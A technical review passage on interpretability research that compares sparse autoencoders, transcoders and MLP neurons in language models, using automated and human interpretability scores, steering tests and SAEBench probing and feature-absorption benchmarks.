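Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. They mainly studied the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with nearly 74,000 latents each. In their "soft-frozen" SAE, every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, while the encoder learned freely. GPT-4o-mini then wrote explanations for 200 latents and predicted which of 100 excerpts would activate each. Its accuracy averaged 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

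This result is less damaging than it looks, because the test concerns only when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was trained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also fixed the encoder vectors at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of the latents then scored above 0.7. Scores were therefore much lower when the encoder vectors were random, although 30% is still a lot for untrained vectors.

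The limit on the decoder also leaves considerable room for learning. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the random starting direction w and a feature's direction f, both of length 1, will be almost perpendicular. The vector 0.8w + 0.6f then satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with f, so a soft-frozen decoder vector can point partly towards what the model represents. Tighter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 hardly changed the results on sparse probing and on editing facts, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did not report interpretability scores for them.

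The soft-frozen SAEs edited facts about as well as the fully trained ones, and slightly better in some runs. Other random baselines did worse. Across all the baselines, layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on editing facts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs. They note that the same baselines would work for transcoders, which they did not test.

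Latents can also be scored by their effect on the model's output. In intervention scoring, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues change a latent's activation while the model generates text and measure how well an explanation fits the effect on that text. Trained SAEs scored clearly differently from randomly initialised ones on this test. The test also helped explain some latents that did poorly on the usual scores. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple pattern in the text that activated it, but switching it on made the model produce words related to reputation.

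### Interpretability and steering

If more interpretable latents are more useful, they should be better for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations to push its writing towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels, and compared each SAE's average interpretability score with its steering score.

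The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between an SAE's interpretability score and how well it steered was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, where tau was 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active latents.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token probabilities. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models. In Gemma 2 2B, the average rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its gain from this selection was about −0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero.

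They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering latents. The measurement doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The gain is a percentage of each SAE's starting score, so an SAE that already steers well needs a larger absolute improvement to show the same gain. Correlating the two also doesn't show how interpretable the selected latents were. The success of the selection supports Arad and colleagues' reply from earlier in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers choose latents by their effect on the output.

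A weak link between the steering and interpretability scores is unsurprising, because steering uses the latent's decoder vector, while the interpretability score depends on when the encoder makes the latent fire.

### What a gap between two methods means

The gap between transcoders and SAEs is unlikely to be due to chance in which latents were sampled. Paulo and colleagues ran detection and fuzzing on about 500 latents per dictionary. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two dictionaries' average scores has a standard error of just under one point, and the reported gaps are several times larger. This calculation leaves out any variation between training runs.

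A real gap in scores can still have several causes. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that wider SAEs scored higher, and that residual SAEs scored slightly higher than MLP-output SAEs, so a fair comparison must match width and account for which activations each dictionary reads. One method may also produce more latents that respond to single tokens, which are easy to explain even in a transformer with random weights. Reporting token entropy alongside the score would help rule this out.

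Averages over randomly chosen latents also give a latent that rarely activates as much weight as one that activates often. A dictionary can therefore have a high average score even if most of the activity on each token comes from a few frequent latents that are hard to interpret.

All the tests above except intervention scoring depend only on when latents fire. Replacing every decoder vector in a trained dictionary with a random one would make the dictionary's output useless, but the latents would fire exactly as before and the scores would not change. A higher score is therefore evidence that a method's latents fire in more recognisable contexts, but it is little evidence that they write anything recognisable.

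This omission probably matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE latent often writes roughly the direction it detects, so a description of what activates it is a reasonable guess at what it writes. A transcoder latent might activate on a surname and write information about nationality, which a description of the surnames would not reveal. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to classify each latent from both its inputs and its outputs, given as up to ten excerpts that strongly activate the latent and the tokens that its decoder vector makes more likely.

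## Human and automated judgements of latents from the same model

### A blind comparison by eye

Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 latents at random from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and another 50 from an MLP-input SAE for the same layer. For each latent, they collected the passages of web text on which it fired most strongly. They shuffled the latents and hid which dictionary each came from until they had judged all 100. For each one, they recorded whether the passages followed a pattern that a person could recognise.

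| Judgement | Transcoder | MLP-input SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but firing on one token whatever the context (included in the first row) | 6 | 16 |

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that transcoder and SAE latents are about equally interpretable. The transcoder led by 6 percentage points (82% against 76%), with a 95% interval of about −10 to +22, so the data are compatible with parity, a modest SAE lead, or a large transcoder lead. They would have needed roughly 720 latents from each dictionary for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. With 50 from each, the true difference would have to be about 23 points for the same chance of detection.

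The last row of the table shows a clearer difference. Among the interpretable latents, 15% of the transcoder's and 42% of the SAE's fired on a single token with no evident dependence on context. The 95% interval for this 27-point gap is about 8 to 47 points. The gap is much less likely than the 6-point lead to be due to sampling chance, but it needs replicating because it is one of several possible comparisons of the same 100 latents.

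The difference plausibly comes from the training target, since an MLP-input SAE has to represent the current token even where the MLP doesn't use it. Both encoders read the same vectors, so the reading location can't explain the difference.

Whether this makes the transcoder's latents easier to interpret depends on what we want from them. A latent that fires on one word is easy to describe, and the rater rightly counted it as interpretable. But a researcher learns little from it, because anyone can see which word is in the text. If we count only latents that are interpretable and depend on context, the transcoder had 35 out of 50 and the SAE had 22. The headline result was nearly a tie partly because the SAE had more of these easy latents.

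The study covered one layer and one pair of dictionaries, and the rater saw only the strongest activations. Nobody tested the patterns on new text, as automated scoring would. Dunefsky and colleagues also found that transcoders could replace the MLP at least as faithfully as SAEs of equal sparsity, but the SAEs in that comparison were trained on MLP outputs, with a learning rate tuned on transcoders.

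### Model judges on four language models

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B in place of a human rater, which let them score many more latents. They trained MLP-output SAEs and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and also trained plain transcoders on Pythia-160M. They used TopK for every dictionary and trained each on 8 billion tokens, taken from Pythia's own training corpus for the Pythia models and from a large web corpus for the other two.

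Llama wrote the explanations and did the scoring. Fuzzing and detection used about 500 latents, while simulation, which takes more compute, used only 50. Paulo and colleagues also replaced the model's MLP output with each dictionary's output and measured the rise in next-token loss. The dictionaries had 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, 65,536 for Pythia-410M and 131,072 for the other two models.

| Model and k | Dictionary | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Simulation | Loss increase (%) |
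|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, k = 32 | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| Pythia-160M, k = 32 | Plain transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| Pythia-160M, k = 32 | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, k = 64 | SAE | 71.8 | 67.2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M, k = 64 | Plain transcoder | 83.7 | 77.5 | – | 1.46 |
| Pythia-160M, k = 64 | Skip transcoder | 86.9 | 81.1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
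| Pythia-410M, k = 32 | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-410M, k = 32 | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, k = 32 | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, k = 32 | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, k = 32 | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B, k = 32 | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The skip transcoder beat the SAE on all three scores in every setting and also did less damage to the model. Its lead in fuzzing, from the top row of the table to the bottom, was 11.8, 15.1, 11.1, 8.5 and 4.1 points, and its lead in detection followed the same pattern. In Pythia-160M with k = 32, the scorer got 25.4% of fuzzing examples wrong for the SAE and 13.6% for the skip transcoder, a reduction of nearly half. In Gemma, the reduction was about a fifth, from 19.5% to 15.4%.

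These results do not establish that the transcoders' advantage shrinks as models grow. At k = 32, the gap was nearly the same in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, although the second model is more than twice as large. The gap was narrower in Llama and Gemma, but those models also have gated MLPs and run attention before the MLP instead of in parallel with it, and their dictionaries were wider and trained on different text. From Pythia-410M to Gemma, the SAE's fuzzing score rose by 2.1 points and the skip transcoder's fell by 4.9. A fair test of size would need several models from one family, and the two Pythia models are the only such pair here.

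Even Gemma's 4.1-point gap is about four times the standard error from sampling 500 latents. The differences in simulation scores are less certain. If individual correlations have a standard deviation of 0.25, then with 50 latents per dictionary the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.05, and Gemma's gap of 0.09 is less than twice that. The table includes no repeated training runs, so it can't show how much scores vary between runs.

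Paulo and colleagues also broke the results down by activation strength. Explanations were less accurate on weaker activations for every method, but accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders, with or without a skip path, than for SAEs. Explanations of transcoder latents also led to fewer false positives, which would matter a great deal in ordinary text, and their scores varied less from latent to latent. Paulo and colleagues suggest that transcoder latents are probably closer to monosemantic across the whole range of activation.

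The result at weak activations also matters for interpreting the blind study. If SAE latents lose coherence faster than transcoder latents as activations weaken, a rater who sees only the strongest examples will miss part of the transcoder's advantage.

### What the skip path contributes

For three of the four models, the table compares an SAE only with a skip transcoder, which has a different encoder input and adds a skip path. For Pythia-160M, it also includes a transcoder without a skip path, so we can examine the two differences separately.

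| Step in Pythia-160M | Fuzzing | Detection | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE to plain transcoder, k = 32 | +10.8 | +8.5 | +0.13 |
| Plain to skip transcoder, k = 32 | +1.0 | +2.2 | −0.50 |
| SAE to plain transcoder, k = 64 | +11.9 | +10.3 | +0.67 |
| Plain to skip transcoder, k = 64 | +3.2 | +3.6 | −0.87 |

The switch to a plain transcoder accounted for 74% to 92% of the gain in interpretability. This switch changes the encoder's input but not the decoder's target. Adding the skip path then contributed another 1.0 to 3.6 points. The smallest of these gains is no larger than the sampling error, which is consistent with the more cautious claim by Paulo and colleagues that the skip path improves reconstruction without reducing interpretability.

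At the same k, the plain transcoder was easier to interpret than the SAE but damaged the model more. Its higher scores may therefore be due to a poorer fit, since an SAE can also score higher by using fewer active latents. When k for the SAE fell from 64 to 32, its fuzzing score rose by 2.8 points and its loss increase went from 0.79% to 1.10%. Extending a line through these two points to the plain transcoder's loss increase at k = 32 gives the SAE a score of about 76%, well below the transcoder's 85.4%. Extending it to the transcoder's loss increase at k = 64 gives the SAE about 78%, compared with the transcoder's 83.7%. Two points are weak support for a line, but a poorer fit probably explains only part of the gap.

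There may also be a problem with the plain transcoder at k = 64. It damaged the model more than the one at k = 32 did (1.46% against 1.23%), although doubling the number of active latents should normally improve the fit. Training problems or ordinary variation between runs could explain this, and either would be a reason to give more weight to the comparison at k = 32.

The skip transcoder avoids the trade-off, since it had both the best interpretability scores and the smallest loss increase. But these scores don't cover the skip path. Its matrix acts on every token and has no list of excerpts for a judge to read, so the high average score applies only to the part of the MLP's output that the latents produce.

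If the skip path added as much to the fuzzing score in the larger Gemma model as it did in Pythia-160M, between 1.0 and 3.2 points, a plain transcoder would beat Gemma's SAE by only about 1 to 3 points. Paulo and colleagues did not train a plain transcoder on Gemma, so we don't know how much the skip path added there.

### How good were the SAEs?

Any advantage of the skip transcoders over the SAEs in Gemma may be due to poor SAE training. The SAEs explained only 16.5% to 21.6% of the variance in the MLP's output, depending on the layer, while the skip transcoders explained 67.1% to 81.7%. An SAE receives as input the same vector it has to reproduce, so a result this low suggests that training went badly.

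The training recipe had no auxiliary loss, a term that many SAE researchers use to revive dead latents by training them to predict some of the remaining error. The transcoders were also trained without it, but its absence may have affected the two differently. The choice of learning rate may also have affected the comparison. In later experiments on a different model, two of the same researchers used a higher peak learning rate for SAEs than for transcoders.

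| Model | Variance explained by SAE | By plain transcoder | By skip transcoder | Skip transcoder's lead in fuzzing at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 75.9–99.4% | 74.3–99.4% | 85.3–99.9% | 11.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8–93.0% | – | 75.8–93.8% | 8.5 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5–21.6% | – | 67.1–81.7% | 4.1 points |

Poorly fitted SAEs can't explain the transcoders' advantage in Pythia-160M. The SAEs for that model explained as much variance as the plain transcoders in the first layer and slightly more in the other five layers that Paulo and colleagues tested, yet they scored about 11 points lower in fuzzing. Across the three models, the interpretability gap was smallest in Gemma, where the SAEs fitted worst. If poor SAEs had inflated the transcoders' advantage, we would expect Gemma to have the largest gap.

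A poorly fitted SAE doesn't necessarily score badly, though. It may learn mainly the most common and obvious patterns, which are easy to explain, and Gemma's SAE had the highest fuzzing score of all the SAEs. A better-trained one could therefore score higher or lower. The variance figures may also exaggerate how bad Gemma's SAEs were. Those SAEs raised the model's loss by 1.6%, close to the 1.5% for Llama's SAEs, which explained several times as much variance. It is safer to base the case for transcoders on Pythia and treat the size of Gemma's gap as unknown.

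### A follow-up on the same pipeline

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) nearly repeated the comparison in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They trained both SAEs and skip transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, with several values of k and three training runs for each setting, and scored them with the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues had used. However, they compared ordinary latents with binary ones, which can only be on or off, rather than SAEs with transcoders. It would not have been an independent replication anyway, because Shabalin and Belrose worked on both papers.

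They tried binary latents because many ordinary latents make sense only when they fire strongly. One skip transcoder latent fired inside Python docstrings across the top 70% of its activation range, but in the bottom 30% it fired in a wide variety of text unrelated to code. So the slower decline that Paulo and colleagues measured for transcoders doesn't mean that weak transcoder activations are reliably coherent.

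Making the latents binary raised the average interpretability score when every latent counted equally. But the binary dictionaries also had more latents that fired extremely often and made little sense. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired, the ordinary dictionaries scored slightly higher in SmolLM2-135M. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, however, the binary skip transcoder led on fuzzing both without weighting (F1 of 0.88 against 0.78) and with it (0.80 against 0.66).

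Paulo and colleagues did not weight their averages by frequency. Weighting them could widen the gap between SAEs and transcoders, narrow it or even reverse it.

Quirke and colleagues also examined a binary latent whose explanation had a perfect score. The latent fired on "search" and related words, which the explanation described well, but it did not fire on other instances of these words in the same passages. The test missed this because it used random passages as non-activating examples, and random passages rarely mention searching. Using non-activating examples that resemble the activating ones would lower the scores. It is unknown whether the drop would be the same for SAEs and transcoders, so the size of the gap between them could change.

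Another experiment sorted the latents of a binary skip transcoder into groups by fuzzing score, with about the same total number of firings in each group, and then switched off one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the model's loss, but two groups with very high scores had a larger effect. So over most of the range, how easily a judge could explain a latent did not indicate how much the model's predictions depended on it.

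### Transcoders compared with neurons

Ameisen and colleagues built much larger transcoders, with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They scored the transcoders with the sort and contrastive evals, using Claude as the judge. On the 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders, the ordinary kind with one dictionary for each MLP. Both did substantially better than the model's neurons, even when only activations above a threshold counted.

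The comparison did not include an SAE, so its results can't show whether transcoders do better than SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues chose transcoders over residual SAEs because transcoder latents interact linearly across an MLP, which makes circuits easier to trace, not because they had found the latents easier to interpret. Their results are good evidence that learned latents do better than neurons on these tests, although Shabalin and Piotrowski later found latents and neurons about equal on Gemma 3 4B when they used only the strongest activations.

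The scores of the cross-layer transcoders improved with size, but larger dictionaries also trained for longer, so we can't attribute the improvement to the number of latents alone. Higher scores also didn't make every concept simpler to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. In the smallest dictionary, one latent was active on six of the prompts, while in the largest, almost half of the "during" latents were active on only one prompt. Each of these latents may have a clear meaning, but a researcher would still have to gather many of them to describe how the model writes a single word.

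The researchers also learned how easily people mislabel a latent. Addition is a convenient test because one can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each latent fires. Some latents fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Using only text examples, the researchers concluded that one of these fires whenever the sum ends in 5, because of what came next in the examples. They made many such mistakes. A rater who finds a pattern in a latent's strongest examples, as in the 2024 blind study, may also have found the wrong pattern.

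### Reading a latent from its connections

With a transcoder, a researcher can also study a latent without reading any of the text on which it fires. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a series of latents in GPT-2 small, under rules that allowed them to trace which earlier latents contributed to each one but not to look at the words in the passages.

For one latent in layer 8, the contributions from the current token came from latents that respond to semicolons. The previous token contributed through a latent for years such as 1971, and earlier tokens contributed through latents for surnames and an opening bracket. Before looking at the text, the researchers guessed that the layer 8 latent fires on semicolons inside citations. Its strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

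This is a stricter test of understanding than spotting a pattern in a list of examples, because the guess could have been wrong. The test depends on the fixed connections between transcoder latents, which SAE latents on either side of an MLP do not have. Dunefsky and colleagues didn't try the same exercise with SAEs, so the result is evidence of what a transcoder makes possible but doesn't measure how much harder the task would be without one.

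### Whether the two comparisons disagree

Transcoder latents were about as interpretable as those of an MLP-input SAE in the human comparison, and much more interpretable than those of MLP-output SAEs in the automated one. At face value, this favours the reading-location hypothesis that latents are easier to interpret when the encoder reads the MLP's input, whatever the decoder has to predict. Residual SAEs scored slightly higher than MLP-output SAEs in the results of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, which also favours this hypothesis because the input to an MLP is a normalised copy of the residual stream.

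But the blind study was so small that the two results may not conflict. Both papers tested Pythia-410M, where Paulo and colleagues measured average fuzzing scores of 78.4% for the SAE and 89.5% for the skip transcoder. Suppose that latents' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that a human rater calls a latent interpretable whenever its score passes some cut-off. If 76% of SAE latents pass, as in the blind study, the cut-off is about 68%, and about 93% of the skip transcoder's latents would pass. The blind study would then have found an average gap of 17 points. This is inside its interval of −10 to +22, so the study could not have ruled out an advantage as large as the one the model judge found.

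The studies also differed in several other ways, any of which could have moved the result.

| | Dunefsky and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAE position | MLP input | MLP output |
| Judge | Human | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Activations judged | Strongest only | Whole range |
| Sparsity rule | L1 | TopK |
| Latents judged per dictionary | 50 | About 500 |
| Transcoder | Plain | Mostly skip |

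The count of single-token latents is some evidence for function prediction, the rival hypothesis that latents improve because training has to capture what the MLP does. The two dictionaries in the blind study took the same vectors as input, and the one trained to predict the MLP's output had far fewer single-token latents. Both hypotheses could be partly right. Using the MLP's input may make latents easier to explain, while predicting its output may make them more likely to depend on context. The data are compatible with this but too few to establish it.

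A test that could settle the matter would compare three dictionaries trained on the same MLP: an MLP-input SAE, an MLP-output SAE and a plain transcoder. They would need the same width, k and training text, but each would need its own tuned learning rate and several training runs to measure the variation between runs. A skip transcoder could be a useful fourth, but using it in place of the plain one would bring back the confusion over the skip path.

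One judge should score all three dictionaries, using activations of every strength and inactive examples that resemble the active ones. People who don't know which dictionary each latent came from should also score a sample. The results should include an average weighted by firing frequency and the share of latents that respond to only one token, because the MLP-input SAE could score well simply by having many latents for individual words. With 1,000 latents per dictionary, the standard error from sampling would be about 0.7 points, small enough to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points between any two dictionaries.

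Matching the fit is harder because an MLP-input SAE reconstructs a different vector from the other two dictionaries, so its error is not comparable with theirs. With the same k, it also has to describe everything in the residual stream with only as many active latents as the transcoder uses for one MLP's contribution. Running all three at several values of k would show whether their interpretability ranking depends on k.

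Such a test would take little compute on models of the size that Dunefsky and colleagues studied. Each of their training runs took between half an hour and three and a half hours on an A100 graphics processor.

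## Benchmark tasks: probing for concepts and feature absorption

Benchmark tasks test whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept that people have already labelled, whereas automated interpretability starts from a latent and describes what it responds to. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) collected eight tests of SAE quality, and researchers have since used two of them, sparse probing and feature absorption, to compare SAEs with transcoders.

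### Predicting a concept from a few latents

Sparse probing tests how well a few latents can identify a concept, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. It runs the dictionary on labelled biographies, averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each text, and picks the few latents whose averages differ most between nurses and everyone else. It then trains a linear classifier on those latents and measures its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the dictionary has isolated the concept. SAEBench has 35 such yes-or-no tasks, which cover professions, product reviews, news topics, human languages and programming languages.

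Paulo and colleagues were surprised that transcoders kept up with SAEs at this, because a transcoder needs latents only for what affects the MLP's output. But they trained their SAEs on MLP outputs, so those SAEs also had no need to represent anything the MLP did not write, which makes the transcoders' disadvantage smaller. An SAE trained on the residual stream would have a real advantage over a transcoder. Paulo and colleagues left out SAEBench's tests of unlearning and concept erasure because those need latents that hold all the information at a position in the residual stream.

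### When a general latent goes silent

Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but if the "lion" latent's decoder vector also includes the direction for the letter L, the SAE can produce the same output with only the "lion" latent active. This is called feature absorption, and it makes the letter-L latent misleading, because a researcher who labels it "starts with L" will not expect the exceptions. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a case in which a first-letter latent failed to fire while another latent carried the letter information that the model used.

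To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier for each first letter on the model's activations and take its direction as the true direction for that letter. They use probing to find the main latents for the letter. For each word, M is the amount that the main latents write along the letter's direction and A is the amount that other latents write along it. Where the main latents fall short of the activation's own component along that direction, the score is

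absorption = A / (A + M).

If the letter-L latent contributes 0.5 on "lion" and the "lion" latent contributes 1.5, the score for that word is 75%. Words without absorption score 0. The dictionary's score is the average over all words that the letter classifier gets right.

The formula assumes that a latent writes what it detects, but a transcoder latent doesn't have to. It could fire on every word starting with L, including "lion", and write something unrelated to spelling, in which case M would be close to zero. The benchmark's default settings count any other latent that writes even slightly along the letter's direction, so the transcoder could get a high absorption score even though its letter-L latent never failed to fire. Paulo and colleagues did not expect transcoders to beat SAEs on this test.

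### The SAEBench results layer by layer

Paulo and colleagues ran both tests on the dictionaries they had scored for interpretability. All figures below are percentages, where higher is better for probing and lower is better for absorption.

| Model and layer | Probing, SAE | Probing, skip transcoder | Absorption, SAE | Absorption, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 10 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 28.6 ± 13.3 |
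| Gemma 2 2B, 14 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 25.0 ± 18.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | 53.3 ± 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 76.1 | – | 24.4 ± 22.0 | 18.8 ± 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 0 | 71.9 | 69.3 | 95.5 ± 5.9 | 60.3 ± 16.3 |
| Pythia-160M, 2 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 14.5 ± 14.3 | 33.5 ± 14.8 |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 67.7 | 69.4 | 19.3 ± 18.7 | 40.5 ± 17.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 8.2 ± 15.8 | 31.3 ± 25.7 |
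| Pythia-160M, 8 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 18.1 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 36.4 ± 28.9 | 33.9 ± 25.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 80.7 ± 12.7 | 4.7 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 30.2 ± 22.1 | 42.3 ± 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 4 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 46.7 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 27.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 6 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 82.6 ± 8.7 | 36.0 ± 14.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8 | 72.2 | 69.9 | 66.1 ± 12.7 | 75.1 ± 10.3 |
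| Llama 3.2 1B, 10 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 44.7 ± 21.0 | 52.3 ± 16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 12 | – | 74.6 | 9.4 ± 11.0 | 45.4 ± 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 14 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 19.9 |

Paulo and colleagues summarise the probing results as similar overall, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. That holds for Pythia, where the skip transcoder led at every layer after the first. In Llama, it led at layer 14 but trailed at layers 8 and 10. In Gemma, the SAE led at layers 10, 14 and 18, by up to 4 points, despite its poor fit. A dictionary that reconstructs badly can still score well on probing because probing, like most interpretability scores, does not depend on what the latents add to the output.

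Some of these gaps are within the noise of the test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench five times on one unchanged SAE for Gemma 2 2B. For probes that used a single latent, the difference between two scores was reliable only if it reached 3.5 points. If that threshold applies here, seven gaps in the table pass it, two in favour of the SAE (both in Gemma) and five in favour of the skip transcoder. Retraining adds more noise. Chanin trained four similar SAE variants three times each, and a different variant scored highest on single-latent probing each time.

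For Pythia-160M, averaged over the six layers, the plain transcoder beat the SAE by 1.0 point and the skip transcoder beat it by 2.9, so about two thirds of the skip transcoder's gain came with the skip path. In the interpretability scores for the same model, the plain transcoder already had most of the gain.

On absorption, the SAE had the lower score on 11 of the 18 layers and the skip transcoder on 7. The error ranges overlap on 13 layers. On the other five, the skip transcoder scored lower on three and the SAE on two. Scores also vary widely within a single model. In Llama, the SAE's ranged from 0.1% to 82.6% and the skip transcoder's from 4.7% to 75.1%. Paulo and colleagues call the results noisy and conclude that both methods absorb features to a similar degree, which is about the strongest conclusion these figures support.

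### Two other comparisons

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used SAEBench to compare an MLP-output SAE with a plain transcoder at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Both dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and each had about 16,000 latents. They also scored the model's own MLP neurons and, as a baseline, neurons from a version of the model with random weights.

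| | Probing accuracy | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 ± 0.161 | 0.087 ± 0.173 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 ± 0.149 | 0.025 ± 0.116 |
| Neurons | 0.827 ± 0.158 | 0.000 ± 0.001 |
| Neurons, random weights | 0.798 ± 0.067 | 0.007 ± 0.013 |

The transcoder did slightly better than the SAE on both tests, but the differences are much smaller than the error ranges. Random neurons (last row) came within 6 points of the transcoder on probing and had less absorption than either dictionary. A low absorption score is therefore weak evidence of quality, since a dictionary can score low simply because it has no whole-word latents to absorb the letter.

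The absorption scores here are also several times lower than those of Paulo and colleagues at the neighbouring layer 14. Their dictionaries were eight times as wide and had about a third as many active latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption usually increases as SAEs get wider and decreases as more latents fire, so these two settings may explain much of the difference. Their effect could easily be larger than any effect of the training target.

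Ye and colleagues also ran RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about an entity, such as Paris's country, can be edited without changing other facts about it. The other facts stayed the same more often with the SAE (98.5%) than with the transcoder (94.0%). But the edits worked only 0.2% of the time with the SAE and 1.0% with the transcoder, and an edit that has no effect will rarely change other facts.

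One of the researchers then judged 50 latents from each dictionary without knowing their source, and found a recognisable pattern in 27 of the transcoder latents and 15 of the SAE latents. Most of the difference came from latents for surface patterns such as single words or punctuation, of which the transcoder had 16 and the SAE had 6, while for broader concepts the transcoder had 11 and the SAE had 9. Surface latents may add little to probing for professions or sentiment, which could be why the benchmark scores were so close.

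*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) compared a new way of approximating MLPs with TopK SAEs and transcoders. When each probe used a single unit, the new method roughly matched the transcoders on news topics and beat the SAEs, which suggests that the transcoders also beat the SAEs. However, the probes used each latent's value before the TopK rule set most values to zero. They therefore tested whether the encoder's direction was informative, and a latent could score well on texts where it never fired.

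### Single neurons on 113 tasks

SAEBench's five probing datasets are a narrow sample. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) assembled 113 tasks and found that probes on SAE latents did no better than ordinary classifiers. Chanin rates the probing metric based on these tasks as the most reliable in the audit. The choice of tasks can change a result. For example, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new SAE design beat its baselines on SAEBench's probing tasks but only marginally on the 113.

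Shabalin and Piotrowski used the 113 tasks to compare transcoders with MLP neurons, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. The figures here come from the fuller of their two probing tables, which uses the best layer for each task and covers nine model-transcoder pairs. Their shorter summary table has somewhat different averages but the same winners. The measure is AUC, another name for AUROC.

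With one unit per probe, the neurons scored higher in all nine pairings, by 0.028 to 0.070. In Gemma 3 4B they averaged 0.877 against the transcoder's 0.849, scoring higher on 70 tasks and lower on 18, with 25 ties. In Gemma 2 2B they scored higher on 87 tasks and lower on 8. With 16 units per probe, the neurons' lead shrank to between 0.012 and 0.031.

This result is surprising because transcoders are meant to improve on neurons, especially as they offered far more units to choose from. One possible reason is that a neuron has some activation on almost every token, while a transcoder latent is usually at zero. Graded values give a classifier more information, even when no single value means much. Consistent with this, when Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons on each token, probing accuracy fell from 0.827 to 0.768, below the random-weights baseline.

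### 1,500 two-word phrases

Transcoders consistently did better on only a few tasks, which involved detecting two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test from 1,500 phrases common on the web, such as "social security" and "public health". For each phrase, half of the 3,200 samples contained it, a quarter contained only the first word and a quarter only the second. A unit that responds to one of the words is therefore not enough to separate samples with the phrase from those without it.

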